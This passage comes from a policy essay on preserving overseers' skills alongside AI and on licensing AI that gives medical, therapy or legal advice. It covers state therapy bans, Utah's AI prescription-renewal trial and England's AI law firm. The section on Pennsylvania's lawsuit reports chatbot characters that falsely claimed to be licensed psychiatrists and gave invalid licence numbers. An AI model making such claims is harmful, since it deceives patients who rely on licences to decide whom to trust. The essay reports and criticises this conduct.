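First licences have a related weakness if candidates can prepare for or take the test with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest website from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a style of practice associated with AI was linked to slower improvement, but there was no such link among those who had reached elite competitions. The study's explanation is that qualifying tests taken without AI admit people who use it to learn and exclude those who use it to avoid learning. The data would also fit if talented people learn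 well from any tool. Still, an unaided test is a sensible minimum for a licence meant to show unaided skill.

### Simulators, practice and a reserve of experts

The armed forces have long had to maintain skills that soldiers may never use for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, says that system developers have struggled for decades to do this cheaply.

Airline pilots normally return to a simulator at least once a year for training and a check of their flying. Each session takes up an expensive machine, an instructor and pilots who could otherwise be carrying passengers. The benefit depends on what they practise. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the instrument failures no better than the other nine. The comparison is very small, but Casner's explanation,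 that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, is plausible. Examiners could vary the failures and introduce them without warning at little extra cost.

Other overseers may not need such expensive equipment. Bainbridge thought fast, accurate reactions required a realistic simulator, but that a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a plant. Casner cites evidence that ordinary computer simulations can maintain reasoning skills. Reasoning seems to fade faster than hand skills, so the practice overseers need most may also be the cheapest to provide.

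Another remedy is to make overseers do some real work without AI. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. But the Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. Telling doctors their unaided results might help more, because they would at least know if they were getting worse.

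Unaided practice can also be worse for patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred with AI than they had before it. For scans, a hospital can largely avoid this problem by having the doctor record an opinion before seeing the AI's. It also has to make sure that doctors don't use AI when they are meant to practise without it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings.

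People are most likely to acquire the skill if they train without AI before they start using it. Casner's pilots had all learned to fly by hand thoroughly, and Casner warns that their good results may not apply to pilots who train differently. Training can still include some AI, since a tutor that gave only hints did no harm to Bastani and colleagues' students. But trainees should have to find and fix errors themselves before they qualify.

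An organisation could also keep a small reserve of specialists and let everyone else's skill fade. Suppose 1,000 overseers face 200 hard cases a year between them. Each would see one about every five years, which is too rarely to learn much. If they passed all the cases to ten specialists, each would see 20 a year. There is little evidence on how well this works, though it looks cheap. The other overseers would still have to recognise a hard case, and the case would have to wait for a specialist. Ten people also couldn't replace an AI that failed everywhere at once.

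### When it is cheaper to let a skill go

Preserving a skill can waste money. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, he says, better technology lets them deal with many of those complications without opening it. Bainbridge also made an exception for plants that are simple and cheap to shut down, where the shutdown should be automatic.

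A simple model shows when retraining is worthwhile. Let $\lambda$ be the number of emergencies each overseer faces per year, $H$ the harm if the overseer can't cope, and $C$ the cost of a training session. Suppose a session fully restores the skill, and the chance of failing to cope then grows by $\delta$ a year. With sessions $T$ years apart, the yearly cost of training and failures is

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{\lambda H\delta T}{2}$$

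which is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda H\delta}}$$

If emergencies become 100 times rarer, the best interval between training sessions becomes ten times longer. Total spending on training falls, but spending per emergency rises tenfold. Bainbridge was therefore right that a very reliable system makes each rescue expensive to prepare for. Once $\lambda H$ drops below $2C\delta$, it is cheaper to stop training and accept the harm.

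Suppose a training session costs $5,000, a failure costs $1 million and an overseer loses the skill completely in two years ($\delta = 0.5$). If each overseer faces an emergency once in 50 years, training once a year is cheapest. Training and failures together then cost $10,000 a year per overseer, compared with $20,000 if nobody trained. If each overseer faces an emergency less than once in 200 years, training costs more than it saves. Airliners are different because the harm from a failure is enormous and a crew can't stop in mid-air, so pilots should keep training even if emergencies become extremely rare.

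In the model, emergencies are independent and somebody notices them. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that a cyber-attack could suddenly take AI away from doctors who have come to depend on it. A hospital can postpone routine examinations for a day, but not for months. An AI can also keep running while making the same mistake on thousands of patients, and no automatic shutdown will help then. Before a regulator lets a skill lapse, the provider should have to show how the service would cope with a long outage and who would detect a repeated mistake.

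## Professional licences when an AI gives the advice

A doctor or lawyer who gives dangerous advice can lose the right to practise, and that threat keeps many of them careful when nobody is checking. The threat doesn't work on an AI, which has no career to lose. Some lawmakers have responded by reserving the work, or the professional title, for humans. Others have adopted sign-off rules, which allow AI to do the work if a licensed person approves the result. A few want to license the AI service itself.

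### Bans on AI therapy

According to Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, seven American states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public. Therapists can use AI for scheduling and billing, and for some other support work if the client consents. They can't let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's law, passed two months earlier, is aimed more directly at AI companies and bars them from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

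Therapists' associations support such laws, partly because a chatbot may agree with a delusion or miss a sign that someone is suicidal. That danger is real, even though therapists also gain from less competition.

The main criticism is that the bans stop the wrong services. People in Illinois can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their divorce because its provider doesn't sell it as therapy, but a company that builds and tests a chatbot for therapy can't offer it as therapy. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among people who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and by much less among people on a waiting list. The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, since the comparison group got no treatment and researchers monitored the conversations. But even if a trial did show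 that, the service would still be illegal in Illinois. The ban would be easier to defend if it exempted services that had passed such a trial.

### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a website where users create chatbot characters and talk to them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he typed that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and claimed that it could judge whether medication might help. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with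 Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five more sites, run by other companies, gave a journalist false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted.

The state accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully by letting a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor talk to the public. That accusation combines two wrongs, practising without a licence and falsely claiming to have one, which need different rules. A false claim is harmful even if the advice is excellent, because patients rely on licences to decide whom to trust. An investigator can also prove it easily, with only a transcript and the public register. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed human is giving the care, and lets the health licensing boards enforce this. Every other state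 could sensibly copy it, because it wouldn't restrict honest services.

Unlicensed practice would be wrong even if Emilie had said at the start that it was a computer program. Here the court's task is much harder, because it must decide whether discussing someone's symptoms and suggesting depression counts as practising medicine. If it does, general-purpose chatbots practise medicine every day for a large share of American adults. If it doesn't, the company could delete the licence claim and leave the rest of the consultation unchanged.

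The company can argue that its characters are fiction. An actor who plays a surgeon on television doesn't need a medical degree. But an actor doesn't answer a particular viewer who asks for help with depression, or back up the answer with a licence number.

Pennsylvania's law lets the state seek an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt. An injunction doesn't compensate patients, so someone harmed by bad advice has to sue the provider separately, as a Florida pastor has done. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

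### Advice that needs a professional's approval

In Senate Bill 903, California's legislature tried to require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment, rather than ban such advice (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*).

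California has a narrower sign-off rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, so an insurer can't leave that decision to an AI. The insurer can still use software to approve a scan immediately. This is a good design because a mistaken refusal can harm a patient's health, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. It also saves reviewers from reading thousands of approvals that nobody would dispute.

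Lawyers work under a looser form of sign-off. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and most states have done so in some form. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that paralegals and other assistants act in line with the lawyer's own duties. In 2012 the ABA changed "Nonlawyer Assistants" in the rule's title to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which made the rule easier to apply to outside services and software.

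The ABA explained how its rules apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, managers at a law firm should set a clear policy on AI, and supervisors should make sure that staff are trained and follow it. How much a lawyer needs to check depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who has tested a program on a small set of contracts may not need to reread every contract it later summarises. This is more practical than requiring the same checks for every output, but lawyers have to guess how much checking a disciplinary committee would consider enough.

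Courts punish lawyers who don't check what AI writes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Having a lawyer sign off on AI's work is a good way to catch this kind of mistake, because the lawyer can look up each case in a minute or two. It is much less reliable for advice on whether to settle, because the lawyer would have to redo most of the work to find an error.

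Sign-off rules leave existing accountability in place. The lawyer or doctor who approves the output can still be disciplined or sued, and often has insurance. But the approval can become a formality. A doctor who approves 400 prescription renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and would take the blame for mistakes that nobody could be expected to catch in that time.

### Should doctors stay in charge?

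Most doctors' organisations want AI to assist doctors, not replace them, which is why the American Medical Association calls it "augmented intelligence". A 2026 article in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, however, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The article predicts that AI alone will soon do these tasks better than doctors who use AI, because human reviewers will make more decisions worse than better.

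Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, publishes the article's opening on its website. Investors in AI companies would profit if hospitals and legislators accepted the article's conclusion, so that conclusion needs support from people who wouldn't. The experiments comparing doctors who use AI with AI alone provide some support, but the claim about getting information from patients still needs testing with real patients.

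The case for physician-led care is partly about accuracy. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical licensing board about a trial of AI prescription renewals there. It argued that a renewal request may be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement between an AI and its reviewers doesn't prove the AI is safe, because both could miss the same problem. The college also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. That warning is fair, but it weakens the college's case for physician-led care, because a doctor with this bias is less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

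The stronger argument is about responsibility. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as the right answer. Better accuracy doesn't remove the need for accountability, because patients will still sometimes be harmed and will need someone to hold responsible. But if doctors really do make the AI's decisions worse, making the AI's provider answerable would be a less harmful way to provide accountability than keeping doctors in charge. Proposals to license AI try to do that.

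### An exam, a residency and a limited licence

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman and colleagues propose licensing medical AI much as states license clinicians. According to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they propose this because the FDA designed its approval process for tools that do one narrow job and come from one manufacturer. With a medical chatbot, one company might build the underlying model, a second adapt it and a third add software, which makes it unclear who should answer for the chatbot.

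Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose a similar plan in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman described to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, and clinicians would review its cases. If it did well enough with a set number of patients, it would get a licence for particular tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, with continuous monitoring, and the AI would pass serious or unfamiliar cases to a human.

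The exam is the weakest part of this plan, because a high score shows much less about an AI than about a person. It could still reject bad systems early with little effort. The supervised period would provide better evidence, particularly because it takes place where the AI will be used. Bergman gives the example of a widely sold program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor's good results did not guarantee good results in other hospitals.

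The *JAMA* article criticises Wachter for predicting that the best care will come from doctors using AI. His plan with Emanuel doesn't depend on whether he is right, since the licence could limit an AI to supervised work or let it act alone, depending on the evidence.

Bressman and colleagues propose a digital licensing board that could put an AI on probation, require a fix or suspend its licence, and would publish a list of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable while the AI had a restricted licence or did riskier work, and liability would move to the developer as the AI became more independent. Developers would therefore pay least when their product was newest and probably made the most mistakes. It would be better to make them share liability from the start.

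Some critics would rather not license software. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises an opinion piece that proposes duties for the organisations that develop and use AI, including accuracy tests, record-keeping and liability for foreseeable harm. (This CLEAR is an association of professional regulators, not the government research service of the same name.) The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a company would have to pay any fine or carry out any repair order against a licensed AI anyway. Calling an AI "licensed" may lead patients to assume that it can do everything a licensed doctor can, so a clinic should tell them exactly which tasks the licence covers.

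Both plans call for new federal bodies, and Bergman's team wants Congress to create one by statute. They remain proposals.

### A model bill for the states

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir, has a faster plan. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would let each state license companies to provide medical care by AI. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI, many based on the institute's template.

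A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years, and would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. It would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a doctor as medical director. Anyone owning 10% or more of the company would have to pass a background check. The company would owe patients a duty of loyalty and could not show them advertisements during care, a protection that many popular health advice websites don't offer.

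Other parts of the bill favour companies too much. If the state did not decide on an application in time, usually within 90 days, a company that swore it met the minimum requirements would automatically get a provisional licence. New rules that seriously limited what AI providers can do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Four seats are for experts in fields such as health technology, AI and ethics, so those four could block any such rule even if the clinicians supported it. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. That may be partly true, but AI companies have an economic interest too, and letting people who share it veto safety rules would be no better.

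The bill also exempts much of the advice people get from AI. A system that suggests diagnoses or treatments for a chronic, non-critical illness would need no licence if the patient decided what to do next. This exemption keeps ordinary chatbots available, but it depends on users recognising when a problem is no longer minor.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing AI in a task that the law normally reserves for licensed prescribers. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask a chatbot from the start-up Doctronic to renew a prescription. The system asks about their health and checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that they have a valid prescription. It can then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the patient to a doctor. The service covers about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and blood thinners, but can't start new treatments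 or renew controlled drugs. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Utah's trial of AI-driven prescription renewals addresses real problems. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, points out that many patients find it hard to reach or afford a doctor, and that doctors who renew prescriptions by email are not paid for it (Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*).

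Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three stages that give Doctronic's AI increasing freedom to renew prescriptions. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. It is unclear how many renewals doctors review in the second stage, because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of them.

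In May, the state published results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 for renewal and passed 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, before deciding on the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

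These are promising numbers for a first stage, but the way the 97% figure was measured favoured the AI. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. Most importantly, they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, a doctor reading the file might also approve a blood thinner.

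Rare harms are also hard to detect. Becker's Hospital Review reported at the launch that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the AI handled that class alone. If 1.2% of renewals were dangerous, or about one in 83, the chance that all 250 would be safe is still about 5% ($0.988^{250} \approx 0.05$). A perfect record would therefore be compatible with that rate, which might be tolerable for an allergy tablet but not for a blood thinner.

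Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after it began. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it, arguing that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026)). The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every prescription. That was reasonable for the first stage, but the state should have consulted the board before the launch, when the board could have influenced which drugs were on the list. Officials have since removed at least one drug, used for irregular heartbeats, and set up a working group with the board.

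Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. In the company's published study of 500 online consultations, the AI's diagnoses agreed with doctors' 80% of the time, but diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether a drug is still suitable. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026) argues that medical boards, not commerce departments, should make such decisions. Boards know more medicine, but their members belong to the profession that AI might replace, so it would be safer for boards and commerce departments to decide jointly.

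The trial was still in its first stage in August 2026. It was due to last a year, so the state will soon have to extend it or let it end. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* notes that moving to the next stage could conflict with federal law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. The FDA told Perrone in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

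### An AI law firm in England

In 2025 England's regulator of solicitors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, authorised an AI service without creating a new kind of licence. It approved Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software can draft letters to the debtor and prepare a claim for the small claims court. The client must approve each step, and the software doesn't suggest earlier court decisions to rely on, because language models too often make them up.

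Garfield is an ordinary regulated firm in other respects. Named solicitors are responsible for what it does, clients can complain about it as they could about any firm, and it must have insurance. The regulator's chief executive, Paul Philip, supported the approval because many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help. His argument is strong for debts too small to justify a lawyer's fee, since the realistic alternative for many creditors is to give up.

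This approach suits narrow, repetitive work where a mistake usually costs money that the insurance can repay. It depends on solicitors who understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it, and would be much harder to extend to a general legal chatbot that advises on divorce, immigration and criminal charges.

### Who can be disciplined, sued and insured

| Approach | Who can be disciplined | Who can be sued | Insurance | Status by December 2026 |
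|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy ban | Anyone offering AI therapy, by fine; therapists also by their board | The provider | No legal AI therapy to insure | In force; seven states have bans |
| Pennsylvania's suit | The company, by injunction | The company | None required | Filed in May 2026 |
| California's SB 903 | The professional who validates the advice | Probably the professional | The professional's own policy | Vetoed |
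| ABA rules for lawyers | The supervising lawyer | The lawyer and firm | Voluntary in most states | In force where states have adopted them |
| Bressman and colleagues' plan | The AI, by suspension or an order to fix it | Clinician and hospital at first, developer later | Not specified | Proposal |
| Cicero Institute's bill | The company | The company, with a cap on some damages at first | Malpractice policy and bond | Basis for bills in several states |
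| Utah trial | The company, by changing or cancelling the trial | Unsettled | Company has an AI malpractice policy | First stage in August 2026 |
| Garfield | The firm and its solicitors | The firm | Compulsory | Authorised in 2025 |

A human licence deters carelessness because it is worth a lot to the person who holds it. Let $V$ be its value to the holder, $q$ the chance that careless work leads to its loss, and $g$ the money or effort that carelessness saves. The threat works on a self-interested holder if

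$$qV>g$$

For a doctor, $V$ is decades of extra income, along with a reputation. For a start-up that is running out of cash, it may be close to zero. A bond of $B$ that the company would also forfeit changes the condition to

$$q(V+B)>g$$

The Cicero Institute's minimum bond of $50,000 equals the revenue from 12,500 renewals at Doctronic's price. If a company handling 100,000 renewals a year could save $1 on each by skipping a safety check, it would save twice the bond in a year. Even certain forfeiture might not deter such a company if it had little else to lose. The bond should grow with a company's number of patients, because the amount it can save by skipping safety checks also grows with that number.

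The same problem affects insurance. The bill gives as an example a policy that pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, though it says cover should reflect the number of patients. Those are ordinary figures for one human doctor. If a faulty update harmed 50 patients and each was owed $200,000, the claims would total $10 million.

Insurance also pays only if somebody is liable. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems it causes, but Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic's insurance policy helps by holding its AI to a doctor's standard, but a patient shouldn't have to depend on the wording of a contract between two companies. The Cicero Institute's bill is clearer because it gives a licensed AI provider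 the same kind of legal duty to patients that a clinician has.

However, the bill would let states cap damages for pain and other non-financial harm while a company has a provisional licence, unless the company was grossly negligent. The cap would hurt retired people most, since they have no wages to claim for. It would also apply when the risks of the service were least well known. If legislators want to encourage new companies, the state could pay the damages above the cap so that injured patients don't bear the loss.

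Individuals should also have a personal stake, because a company can pay a fine with its investors' money. Garfield's solicitors could lose their right to practise. The Cicero Institute's medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs, yet would supervise a system that might treat more people in a week than a doctor sees in a lifetime. If an executive hides safety problems, regulators should at least be able to bar that person from running another medical AI company.

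### Licensing software that changes

An AI's licence should cover only the version that passed the tests, unlike a doctor's, which covers the same person for years. Bressman and colleagues would rerun the AI's tests every year, which is too slow for a product that changes every month. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

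Retesting everything after every small correction would also be a mistake, because it would delay safety fixes. The FDA already lets manufacturers of AI medical devices describe in advance what they plan to change and how they will test it, and then make those changes without a new application. A licence could work the same way. Correcting a spelling mistake in a question would need only a record, adding a new class of drugs would need fresh evidence for those drugs, and replacing the underlying language model would mean repeating the main tests and part of the supervised period. The provider should release each important update to a small share of patients first and keep the previous version ready in case results get worse.

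Investigators also need to reconstruct what happened to a patient who was harmed months earlier. The Cicero Institute's bill would require companies to keep a copy of every version of the AI they used, including its instructions and decision rules, for two years. This is one of the bill's best ideas, but it doesn't cover parts the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which may have made the mistake. Two years is also too short. In many states, a patient could sue before the deadline for malpractice claims and find that the company had lawfully deleted the evidence, even though the bill requires insurance to continue for a year after that deadline.

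The licensed company could fix much of this through its contract with the model's supplier. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, and to keep old versions available for investigators. A company that can't get those terms shouldn't let that model treat patients without supervision.

Suspending a doctor protects patients and warns other doctors. Withdrawing a faulty version of an AI protects patients faster, because it removes every copy at once, but it deters nobody unless the company loses money or freedom to operate. A company might also escape its record by retiring a disciplined model and launching a nearly identical one under a new name. The public list of disciplined models that Bressman and colleagues propose should therefore also name the companies and executives responsible, so that their record carries over to the next version.
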